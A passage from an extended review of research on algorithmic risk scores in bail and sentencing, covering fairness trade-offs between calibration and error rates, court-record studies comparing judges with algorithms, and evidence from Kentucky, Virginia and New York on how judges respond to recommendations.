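| False positive rate | 40% | 17% | 56% | 6% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 16% | 80% |

The budget is still 0.044, but all of it now consists of unequal errors. Only a more accurate score, or a smaller difference between the groups, would reduce the total. In tests on benchmark data, Elzayn and Goldin found that many techniques for making predictions fair mostly exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and that those that lower accuracy tend to increase the budget. Greater accuracy therefore helps fairness here, but courts have limited room to improve it because elaborate models add little when they have the same few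 facts. Unfairness in opposite directions also cancels out in the budget, so a small total does not guarantee that each part is small.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose Spanning, a criterion weaker than calibration that keeps some of its attractive properties and is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. It is not yet known whether a judge would find a score that met only Spanning as easy to use as a calibrated one. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results from particular combinations of measures to every finite checklist of them. It also shows that when base rates differ, removing all information about group from a defendant's data, both overall and separately among people with and without the outcome, leaves data with no predictive value.

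The identity fixes how many people an instrument flags wrongly, but a court decides what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova notes that federal probation officers use one risk score to target efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may benefit the person who receives it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues that the error that matters most depends on the use, with false positives mattering most for detention and false negatives for a screening test that triggers a second look.

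If the outcome in the worked example were a missed hearing and a flag led to a text message, the 200 people wrongly flagged in group A would get a reminder they did not need. People who missed court without being sent a reminder would have the complaint. The original instrument fails to flag 40 percent of those who miss court in each group, while the calibrated one fails to flag 16 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B. Choosing the calibrated instrument would therefore move the grievance from group A to group B.

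## Court records comparing judges with algorithms

A court deciding whether to stop using a risk score that makes uneven mistakes also needs to know whether judges alone would make worse ones. Economists have used court records to estimate what would happen if an algorithm chose whom to release, and whether judges who override a recommendation have useful information that the algorithm lacks.

The selective labels problem makes both comparisons difficult. If an algorithm would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, no record shows whether the defendant would have appeared in court.

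### Strict judges, lenient judges and luck

Many courts assign cases to judges by rota. New York City uses a rotating calendar to assign judges to shifts, so two people arrested at the same time and place may get a strict judge or a lenient one largely by luck. Over thousands of cases, judges on comparable shifts see similar defendants, so any differences in their results are probably due to the judges.

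In an invented example, three judges hear comparable cases, and 80 of every 100 defendants have a low risk score. A released defendant "fails" if police arrest him again or he misses court.

| Judge | Released, all defendants | Failed, of those released | Released, low scorers | Failed, of low scorers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 12% | 80% | 10% |
| Middle | 80% | 14% | 90% | 11% |
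| Lenient | 90% | 16% | 95% | 11.5% |
| *Extended to full release* | *100%* | *18%* | *100%* | *12%* |

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everybody, so that almost no outcomes are missing. Real courts rarely have such a judge, so researchers plot each judge's failure rate against the release rate and extend the line to 100 percent, as in the bottom row. If all 100 defendants went free, 18 would fail. The strict judge's 70 released defendants account for 8.4 of those failures, leaving 9.6 among the 30 in jail, or 32 percent. The method estimates the average failure rate for the jailed group but cannot identify which defendants would have failed.

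The last two columns repeat the exercise for low scorers alone. An algorithm that released exactly those 80 people would have a failure rate of 12 percent. The middle judge also releases 80 of every 100 but chooses different people, and the failure rate is 14 percent, two percentage points higher. Releasing 80 people at random would give a rate of 18 percent, so this judge does better than chance.

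The estimate's weak point is extending the line to the few people whom even the lenient judge jails. If they are far more dangerous than the trend implies, 18 percent is too low. The estimate is most reliable where some judges already release nearly everyone.

### The early case from New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made the early case for letting an algorithm decide. Two of them, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, also helped prove the theorem about calibration and balance. The team trained gradient-boosted decision trees on about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Each tree sorts defendants by successive splits, for instance by age and then by number of prior arrests, and the method builds many trees in turn and combines their predictions.

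One of their comparisons uses only defendants whose outcomes are on record, so it does not need an extended line. In the invented example, the lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 14.4 of them fail. Suppose the algorithm would also jail ten of those 90. If five of the ten failed, the other 80 include 9.4 failures, compared with 11.2 among the 80 released by the middle judge.

In a simulation of citywide policy, the algorithm cut failures to appear in court (labeled "crime" in the study) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear. Failure to appear was the only risk that judges were required to consider under New York law. Violent crime also fell, and Kleinberg and colleagues reported that a court could make these gains while reducing racial disparities. The policy would release some people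 whom judges had jailed, so these figures depend on an estimate of what those people would have done if released.

The simulation also assumes that the court carries out all the algorithm's choices, and it measures success by outcomes that an algorithm can predict. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges might care particularly about violence or racial inequality, and they tested for both. According to Arnold and colleagues, judges in those years typically received a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist, so the simulation compares an elaborate algorithm with judges who already had a simple one.

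A later, more cautious estimate by Ashesh Rambachan is that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This figure is a minimum, so it does not show whether most judges make such mistakes. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, consider these predictions hard even for experienced judges because people handle probabilities badly.

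Some of these researchers have ties to the development of such tools. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), who both worked on the 2018 study, acknowledge that the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency paid the University of Chicago Crime Lab to build New York City's algorithm.

### Judges who override a recommendation

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023, later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*) studied judges who received an algorithm's advice but could reject it. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city whose pretrial agency has given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s.

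The city's own instrument scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and again on the risk of new arrest. It recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrest, about 16 percent of cases, and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins. Judges generally decide from a written report before the hearing, which takes place by video, lasts under five minutes and almost never includes the prosecutor. This reliance on the report makes the decisions easier to study, because the report contains nearly everything the judge knew.

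The judges gave some weight to the algorithm's recommendations. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention. Yet defendants were released in 54 percent of the cases where the algorithm recommended detention, and stayed in jail in 12 percent of those where it recommended release. Angelova and colleagues count all of these as overrides, including cases in which the judge set cash bail and the defendant could not pay it. Some "harsh overrides" may therefore reflect the defendant's inability to pay more than the judge's view of the risk.

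To measure skill, they compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, as with the middle judge in the example. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order has the same failure rate as the algorithm at that release rate, so strictness alone does not affect measured skill. A judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently.

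On this measure, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Across all 62 judges, overrides raised the failure rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had chosen the same number of people at random. A more elaborate algorithm, built like the one for New York, lowered the failure rate by only another 0.4 percentage points, which fits the evidence from Broward County that complicated formulas add little.

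The 90 percent figure is fairly robust. With no assumption about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, so the result depends on the near-random assignment of cases. But when Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possible outcome beyond that, the share was still at least 87 percent.

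The comparison with chance is much less certain. The margin of error on the 69 percent runs from about 42 to 97 percent. The result also implies that the people judges jailed were safer, on average, than those they released. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those failed. The estimated rate for all defendants is 14.7 percent, so only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have failed. That would be odd, though it is possible. If the true rate for all defendants were 16.7 percent, which is within the margin of error, the rate for the jailed group would be 21 percent and the judges would do better than chance.

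### What the better judges do differently

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. The data are too noisy to say confidently which judges these are, so Angelova and colleagues formed a "high-skill" group of all judges with more than a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm. The group probably includes some judges who do not beat it, but on average its failure rate was still 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the remaining judges' was 3.5 points higher. Luck does not explain the whole difference, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half.

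Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it uses. Experience, party, race, sex and having a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but that was the only clear result among several traits tested and may be due to chance.

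The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacks. The weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone or with an address in another state, although neither fact predicted failure well in the study. New York's instrument counts a missing telephone, so this may vary by city. The weaker judges were also more willing to release defendants whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors predicted failure.

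The weaker judges also reacted more to unrelated cases. After they heard the case of a defendant charged with homicide or another serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows the rate at its lowest two shifts after the case, down about 12 points. The better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the decline was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants.

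In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and the defendant's finances. Their decisions were consistent with this. For defendants with the same score, they set cash bail about 10 percentage points less often and ordered drug or alcohol conditions about 9 points more often.

If treatment or supervision prevents failures, part of the better judges' results may come from the conditions they set rather than from knowing whom to release. The algorithm could not match that part of their performance by ranking defendants more accurately.

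### Limiting judges' discretion

The simplest response to these findings would be to forbid overrides. Angelova and colleagues estimate that, at the judges' existing release rates, this would prevent about 300 offences and missed hearings a year, worth $2.8 million. They also estimate that releasing everyone, which requires no algorithm, would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover $58 million in earnings and government benefits. Under that policy, the share of released defendants who offend or miss a hearing would fall, but the number of these failures would rise from about 13 to 15 for every 100 defendants because more people would be released.

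A ban on overrides would also bind the judges who improve on the algorithm. A court could instead allow overrides only by judges with a good record, but it would need many cases to assess each judge, and the estimates for individual judges are imprecise even after more than three years. Limiting the permitted reasons looks more practical. For example, a court could allow an override for untreated addiction but not for lack of a telephone. Regular feedback on what released defendants went on to do might also help, as it did for the lay people who predicted arrests in Broward County. None of these options has been tested in the city, so any estimate of how much of the gain would remain is a guess.

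Pressure on judges to follow recommendations more often is not enough to produce the simulated gains. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate of misconduct changed little. The extra compliance only added detentions, whereas the simulated gains come from replacing some detentions with others.

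### Racial discrimination by judges and by algorithms

The same method can address a limitation of the audits of error rates by race, which cover only people whom a court released. Arnold and colleagues used it on New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. White defendants were 6.8 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be released. Part of that gap might reflect a difference in risk, so they compared defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. This required the failure rate of all defendants of each race, including those in jail, which they estimated by extending the line across judges.

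They conclude that 4.2 of the 6.8 points come from judges treating people with the same potential for misconduct differently. They call this disparate impact, after the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever its intent. By their most conservative estimate, 87 percent of judges made decisions with some disparate impact.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, then applied the measure to an algorithm of the kind that Kleinberg and colleagues used. The algorithm had no information on race and recommended release at the judges' average rate of 73 percent. The gap in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct was 7.9 percentage points, nearly twice the judges' gap. A simpler formula inspired by the PSA produced a gap of 6.7 points.

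These results are consistent with the 2018 claim that a court could reduce crime and racial disparities together, because a court can adjust an algorithm to do so. But they show that leaving race out of the formula is not enough to reduce the disparities.

The 7.9 points combine two quite different gaps. The approximate shares below follow from the estimates in the 2020 paper.

| Share whom the algorithm would release | White | Black |
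|---|---|---|
| Defendants who would not fail | 85% | 83% |
| Defendants who would fail | 65% | 49% |

Most of the disparity is in the second row. Among defendants who would go on to miss court or have a new arrest, the algorithm was much more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants. Among those who would have done neither, the group at the centre of ProPublica's complaint, the gap was small and not statistically significant at this release rate.

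Comparing people with the same outcome means comparing error rates, so the objections to error rates apply here too. The estimated failure rates were 35 percent for white defendants and 44 percent for Black defendants. Because these base rates differ, the theorem implies that no calibrated score can treat the two groups equally on this measure unless it predicts perfectly. Arnold and colleagues call the result discrimination, but Hedden or Corbett-Davies could accept all the figures and still reject that label. The case against the judges is stronger because a further model of their decisions, based on the defendants they only just released or detained, provided evidence of racial bias in addition to the effect of different average risks.

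When Arnold and colleagues measured the algorithm's disparity using released defendants alone, as an ordinary audit would, they got a figure only 1.2 points lower. Selective labels therefore mattered little for this purpose in New York, where judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants. They could matter more in a court that jails more people.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) then designed algorithms without the disparity in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. They measured how much each input, such as prior arrests, differed between white and Black defendants with the same potential outcome, and removed that difference before making predictions. The new algorithms eliminated discrimination on their measure and also predicted better, because they corrected for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. The theorem implies, however, that the same score from such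 an algorithm should correspond to a somewhat different risk for each race.

### Other aims, and policies nobody has tried

Every comparison in this literature counts it as a mistake when a judge releases a riskier person in place of a safer one, though the judge may have had a good reason. Angelova and colleagues respond that the law in the city they studied allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also tested whether the weaker judges did worse because they cared more about some kinds of misconduct. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they divided the defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse in every subgroup.

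These tests work well for a judge who worries more about violence than about missed hearings, but less well for one who considers what jail would do to the defendant. Suppose one man has a 20 percent risk and cares alone for two children, and another has an 18 percent risk and no dependants. A judge who frees the first and jails the second scores lower on the measure of skill. Many people would still prefer that decision, even where the law does not permit judges to consider the children.

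The objection is close to decisive at sentencing, where risk is only one of several considerations the law allows. Judges in Virginia do pursue aims that the state's risk score leaves out. Angelova and colleagues, whose 90 percent figure comes from bail decisions, accept that the impact of discretion is hard to estimate at sentencing.

No court has put these simulated policies into effect. If a court adopted the New York algorithm, its judges would reject some of the recommendations, as judges in the mid-Atlantic city did in more than half of the cases where their algorithm recommended detention. The gains would then shrink, unless the recommendations the judges rejected were the mistaken ones. Results also depend on the algorithm and the judges. In the Dane County trial, the PSA's recommendations alone did worse than the judge.

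## Court records of how judges respond to scores

An algorithm can produce its simulated gains for defendants only if judges act on its advice. Courts record both the recommendation and the decision, so it is easy to count how often the two match. It is much harder to tell whether the recommendation changed the decision, because a judge who reads the criminal record behind a score will often reach the advised decision anyway.

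### How often decisions match the advice

In New York City, staff give the results of the Release Assessment to the judge, the prosecutor and the defence before arraignment, the defendant's first court hearing. Goh and colleagues compared the assessment's recommendation with the judge's decision in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. "Released" in the table means released on recognizance, without supervision or bail.

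| Charge | Share with advice to release | Released, when advice was to release | Not released, when advice was against it | Released, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% | 25% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% | 42% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% | 78% |

In violent felony cases with a recommendation to release, judges set bail or ordered detention 41 percent of the time and ordered supervised release in another 29 percent of cases. Even among people charged with violent felonies who had the best possible score, judges released only 39 percent on recognizance, so borderline scores do not explain these decisions. Yet 96 percent of released people with that score attend every court date.

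Judges followed advice to release in 48 percent of violent felony assault cases but only 11 percent of firearm and weapon cases. Some of these overrides may have a legal basis. New York law does not let judges set bail because a defendant seems dangerous, but it does require them to consider some facts that the instrument leaves out, including, since 2022, any history of using or possessing firearms.

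These rates don't measure how much the advice influenced judges. Judges released 78 percent of all misdemeanour defendants, so if they had ignored the advice and it had been unrelated to anything they considered, they would still have "followed" about 78 percent of the recommendations to release. The actual rate was only five points higher. The advice may not explain even that difference, because old warrants and open cases lower the score and also worry judges. Goh and colleagues stress that they cannot tell from their data whether judges looked at the advice. Some overrides may therefore come from judges who never read it.

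The instrument recommended release at nearly the same rate for each racial group, with 78 percent of Black and 77 percent of white defendants charged with violent felonies recommended for release. Judges followed that recommendation for 26 percent of the Black defendants, 32 percent of the Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of the white defendants. The gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 once Goh and colleagues controlled for borough, year, age, sex, charge category, criminal record and living situation.

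The researchers argue that judges give too much weight to convictions, warrants and unstable housing, which the score already includes. A judge who weighs an old warrant against a defendant despite advice to release him is counting the warrant twice. The remaining nine points might reflect racial bias, or details of the cases that the researchers couldn't see because they had only broad categories of charge.

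Judges' responses also varied by borough. For nonviolent felonies, Bronx judges followed advice to release 72 percent of the time, compared with 39 to 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

Elsewhere, overrides have often favoured the defendant. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) found that judges' decisions in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, matched the recommendation in 61.5 percent of cases. They were more lenient in 24.2 percent and stricter in 14.3 percent.

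*Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) found that judges' decisions matched staff recommendations in 53 percent of 8,486 cases in a large southeastern county. Staff recommended detention for 78 percent of defendants, and judges released 55 percent of them. When staff recommended release, judges detained 19 percent. But the PSA's release conditions matrix has no option for detention, and staff recommended detention even for most people with low scores. The judges may have been rejecting the staff's opinions more than the PSA.

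### Kentucky's 2011 law

Researchers have a better chance of measuring how advice influences judges when a law changes that advice on a known date. Kentucky passed such a law in 2011. It required judges to consider a defendant's risk level and made release without cash bail the default for anyone at low or moderate risk, though judges could override that default.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the law. The median judge released 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail. Some judges did so for more than 70 percent, and others almost never did.

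The Intercept (2020), citing a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, reports a larger initial effect. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. The 13 points are not directly comparable with the four points because they include defendants who would otherwise have paid bail and gone home. Those defendants benefit from an order that requires no money, but the order does not add to the number of people released.

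Stevenson attributed the decline to judges returning to their old habits. Comparing outcomes over time cannot isolate the effect of the recommendations, however, because the law made several changes at once. It also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they could previously ignore. And it told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which affected who came before a judge.

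### Separating the recommendation from the score

Kentucky judges already had access to the risk levels, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could isolate the effect of the recommendations. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reproduces the instrument, which has twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. An open case added 7 points, far more than any other item. Totals of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high.

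A court officer phoned the judge within 24 hours of the booking and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention the defendant's risk level but not the points. From June 2011, the officer had to give the level and, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not high-risk ones, a recommendation to require no money bail. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

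The legislature set its cut-off at 14 points, but Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. About 90 percent of cases fell below the legislature's cut-off, whereas before the law judges had required no money in only 32 percent of cases.

The study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, a period when the scoring rules did not change. Albright left out offences for which the law discouraged arrest and calculated each defendant's points from the records.

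First, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, before and after the law. The rate of release without cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants started at 31 percent and rose by 15 percentage points, or about half, relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, which hardly changed.

Second, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off, who had almost the same risk. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to go free without cash bail. But those just above it were also labeled "high" instead of "moderate" risk and were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in release without cash bail was 6.5 points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

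Third, some of those 6.2 points might come from judges who began considering the risk levels only when the law required it. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Boundary | What changes there after the law | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | Label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
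| Moderate to high | Label and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

At the lower boundary, the label already had about 80 percent of its later effect, which suggests that judges had been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Corrected for the other 20 percent, the recommendation's own effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. This is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent, since only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 went free without cash bail.

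The main weakness is that the period before the law covers less than three months, which makes the old gaps imprecise. The correction also assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both boundaries. Still, the rise appears at every score from 0 to 13, and it changes little when Albright controls for different facts about the case.

In absolute terms, an increase of 30 to 40 percent means one more person released without cash bail for every 16 to 22 defendants near the cut-off. Among defendants with a score of 13, the share released without cash bail rose from 18 percent to about 28 percent, so judges still overrode the recommendation roughly seven times in ten.

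Albright's result is compatible with the decline Stevenson found. Albright's data stop in mid-2013, and the method compares low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones. If judges later became stricter with everybody, the overall release rate would fall even if the recommendation's effect stayed the same.

### Blame and other explanations

Albright sets out two theories of why a recommendation might matter. In both, the judge weighs two costs. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant released without cash bail misses court or is arrested, and *B* the blame the judge would then face. Let *d* be the chance that cash bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *J* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge sets cash bail if

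*pB* > *dJ*.

Judges risk more blame for wrongly releasing a defendant than for wrongly jailing one. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge looks careless to the public, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

Under the first theory, a recommendation only informs the judge's estimate of *p*. Kentucky judges already had the risk levels, so the new recommendations should not have changed their decisions. Under the second theory, a recommendation to release lowers *B*, because the judge can point out that the legislature advised it. Suppose that *p* is 20 percent, *B* is 10, *d* is 50 percent and *J* is 3. Because *pB* is 2 and *dJ* is only 1.5, the judge sets cash bail. If the recommendation cuts *B* to 7, *pB* falls to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the estimated risk is still 20 percent.

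The rise in releases contradicts the first theory. Albright also tested the theory on people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, about 7 percent of cases. Any judge could already see that they were low-risk, so the label added no information. Still, their rate of release without cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

This is good evidence that recommendations do more than convey predictions, but weaker evidence that they work by reducing blame, because other explanations also imply a rise.

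One explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to drift towards the first number or option they hear. A judge who hears "release without bail" may start from there and look for reasons to depart from it. Another is that agreeing saved effort. An override needed only a few words of explanation, but even that was more work than agreeing on a call lasting a few minutes. The result for people with no risk factors fits this explanation at least as well as it fits fear of blame. These defendants seldom get into trouble, so a judge had little reason to fear blame for releasing them and little need for political cover.

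The recommendation was part of a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought the law required them to give it weight. If so, the same advice from a software company or a court office might have much less effect. The labels also came without probabilities, so judges may have inferred from the advice to release moderate-risk defendants that "moderate" was safer than it sounded. The recommendation would then have given them information about risk, but that cannot explain the rise among people with no risk factors.

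Albright offers anecdotes in support of the blame theory. Judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, and critics objected partly because the bail did not fit his risk assessment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large courts, found that they cited scores selectively to justify harsh decisions.

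New York's figures for violent felonies also fit the theory, since judges followed advice against release 96 percent of the time but advice to release 30 percent of the time. The southeastern county fits less well, because judges there released more than half of the people staff had recommended detaining, which exposed the judges to more blame if something went wrong.

Reduced blame is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for Kentucky, but Albright did not measure blame directly. A sharper test would be whether recommendations influence judges more when the charge is likely to make the news. Albright notes that the blame theory could also explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city became stricter after an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime. However, that finding is about their general strictness, not their response to recommendations.

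### Virginia's sentencing worksheet

At sentencing, judges have more legitimate reasons to depart from a score. Virginia introduced its worksheet for drug, theft and fraud offences statewide in July 2002, with a cut-off meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of eligible offenders. For those offenders, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment. This is usually probation for a person facing a short jail term, while a person facing more than a year in prison may get either probation or a shorter stay in jail.

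In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that judges changed their sentences in response to the worksheet but departed from it in systematic ways. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

In the working paper of the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the recommendation probably caused the difference. Some of its effect may have come through prosecutors, who had the worksheet during plea negotiations. Still, fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative punishment received one. The strictest judges granted it to about 20 percent of them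 and the most lenient to almost 70 percent.

To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the worksheet was introduced. Before its introduction, 79 percent of eligible offenders went to jail or prison, and 19 percent had a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing. In the *Online Appendix* to their published paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate that the worksheet increased incarceration by 1.0 percentage points and new convictions by 0.8 points, though neither estimate is clearly different from zero. With six or eight years of data instead of four, the increase in new convictions is about one point and is statistically significant.

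Sentencing can jump at the cut-off without changing overall. Suppose that before the worksheet, judges jailed 80 of every 100 offenders with scores near the cut-off. With the worksheet, they jail 77 of every 100 just below it and 83 of every 100 just above. The jump is six points, but the average is still 80. Stevenson and Doleac found offsetting changes of this kind, with shorter sentences for people with low scores and longer ones for people with high scores. The state had designed the worksheet to help people who got the tick, but judges seem to have also treated the lack of a tick as a reason for a harsher sentence.

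Judges departed most clearly from the scores on age. Among offenders with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older offenders did. Youth adds a lot to the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency.

A judge who spares a 19-year-old jail may know the risk, but comparisons of judges with algorithms count this leniency as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies therefore overestimated judges' prediction errors. They expect a reluctance to jail teenagers to affect bail decisions too. Bail law, however, gives judges less room to act on that reluctance.

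Some departures are harder to defend. With the same controls, Black offenders received sentences about an eighth longer than other offenders did. The worksheet did not detectably change the racial gap statewide, but the gap widened in the courts where judges responded to the worksheet most. Judges there were more lenient toward white offenders with high scores than toward Black offenders with the same scores.

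Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the worksheet's recommendations. The incarceration rate would have fallen by about 19 percentage points if "alternative" meant no jail or prison for every offender who received that recommendation, and by 7 points if it meant a year in jail for those facing prison. Judges' actual use of the worksheet raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older offenders, and full compliance would have raised it by 15 points.

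Departures by judges only partly explain the lack of a safety gain. Stevenson and Doleac found that prison made high-risk people less likely to reoffend for up to seven years after sentencing, so increased reoffending doesn't seem to have cancelled the benefit of locking them up. But the worksheet's predictions were weak. Its AUC was 0.579, and a much more complex model that used many more facts, including race, reached only 0.591. Following a tool that ranks people this poorly can't prevent much crime. The worksheet's use seems to have declined over the years, perhaps because judges noticed that it was not very informative.

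Virginia's separate instrument for sex offenders offers some support for the blame theory. Sentences for rape became shorter on average after the state introduced it in 2001, even though high scores raise the top of the recommended sentence range by 50, 100 or 300 percent and no score lowers it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield" for leniency. In interviews, many judges had said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who would not have. But the group of defendants is small, and the scores may simply have persuaded judges that many of them were less dangerous than the judges had thought.

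*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore the state's sentencing instrument. It attributes this more to organisational causes, such as differing county customs for presentence reports, than to distrust of algorithms.

### Reforms that arrive with the score

Courts rarely adopt a risk instrument without making other changes. When Mecklenburg County switched from the VPRAI, the Virginia pretrial instrument, to the PSA in June 2014, it also trained court staff and encouraged them to release people without financial conditions unless the risk was high. These other changes probably accounted for most of the effect on bail decisions.

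Redcross and colleagues used 93,950 cases from 2012 to 2015 to compare outcomes after the change with a projection of the earlier trend. Six months after the change, 36 percent of low-risk defendants had cash bail, compared with a projected 50 percent. The share who spent time in jail at the start of the case was 55 percent, compared with a projected 71 percent.

Most of the fall in cash bail and detention in Mecklenburg came from decisions by magistrates, who make the first decision just after the arrest, without a PSA report. Staff prepare the report only for people the magistrate has not released, and a judge sees it at the next hearing. The judges, who did have the scores, changed their decisions very little.

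The county had used the VPRAI since 2011, so the study provides little evidence about introducing a score where judges have none. The magistrates were also releasing more of the easy cases, which left the judges with people for whom the PSA was less likely to matter. Court attendance hardly changed. New charges among high-risk defendants were somewhat above the projection, at 45 percent rather than 40 percent, but a change in the mix of cases over the same period may explain the difference.

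The same caution applies to New Jersey, the standard example of a successful reform. Stevenson and Doleac noted in 2018 that its jail population fell steeply after a reform that included risk assessment, but the same reform nearly eliminated money bail. They also noted that New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, whereas Kentucky's face elections, and that both recent governors had supported reform. New Jersey judges may have had less to fear from releasing people, whether or not they used a score.

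### If judges followed more often

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared judges who often follow recommendations to release with judges who seldom do. Fifteen percent of judges followed these recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and area explained some of the variation, but half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers knew about the judge.

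The judges who most often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as the judges who least often followed them, but defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the stricter judges followed the recommendations more often, they could release more people without affecting public safety.

That result is encouraging, but it is mainly about leniency. A judge who released everyone would follow every recommendation to release, even without reading the recommendations. The study therefore supports releasing more of the people the instrument rates as safe, but it does not show that the instrument made the lenient judges lenient. It is also surprising that so many extra releases had no adverse effect. One possible reason is that detention prevents some offences while a person is in jail and causes others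 later. Bechtel and colleagues cite research in which detained people became more likely to be arrested again.

Anwar and colleagues also found that racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed recommendations more often. Evidence from Kentucky seems to contradict this. In another draft of the paper on the state's law, Albright found that recommendations to release widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed them more than others.

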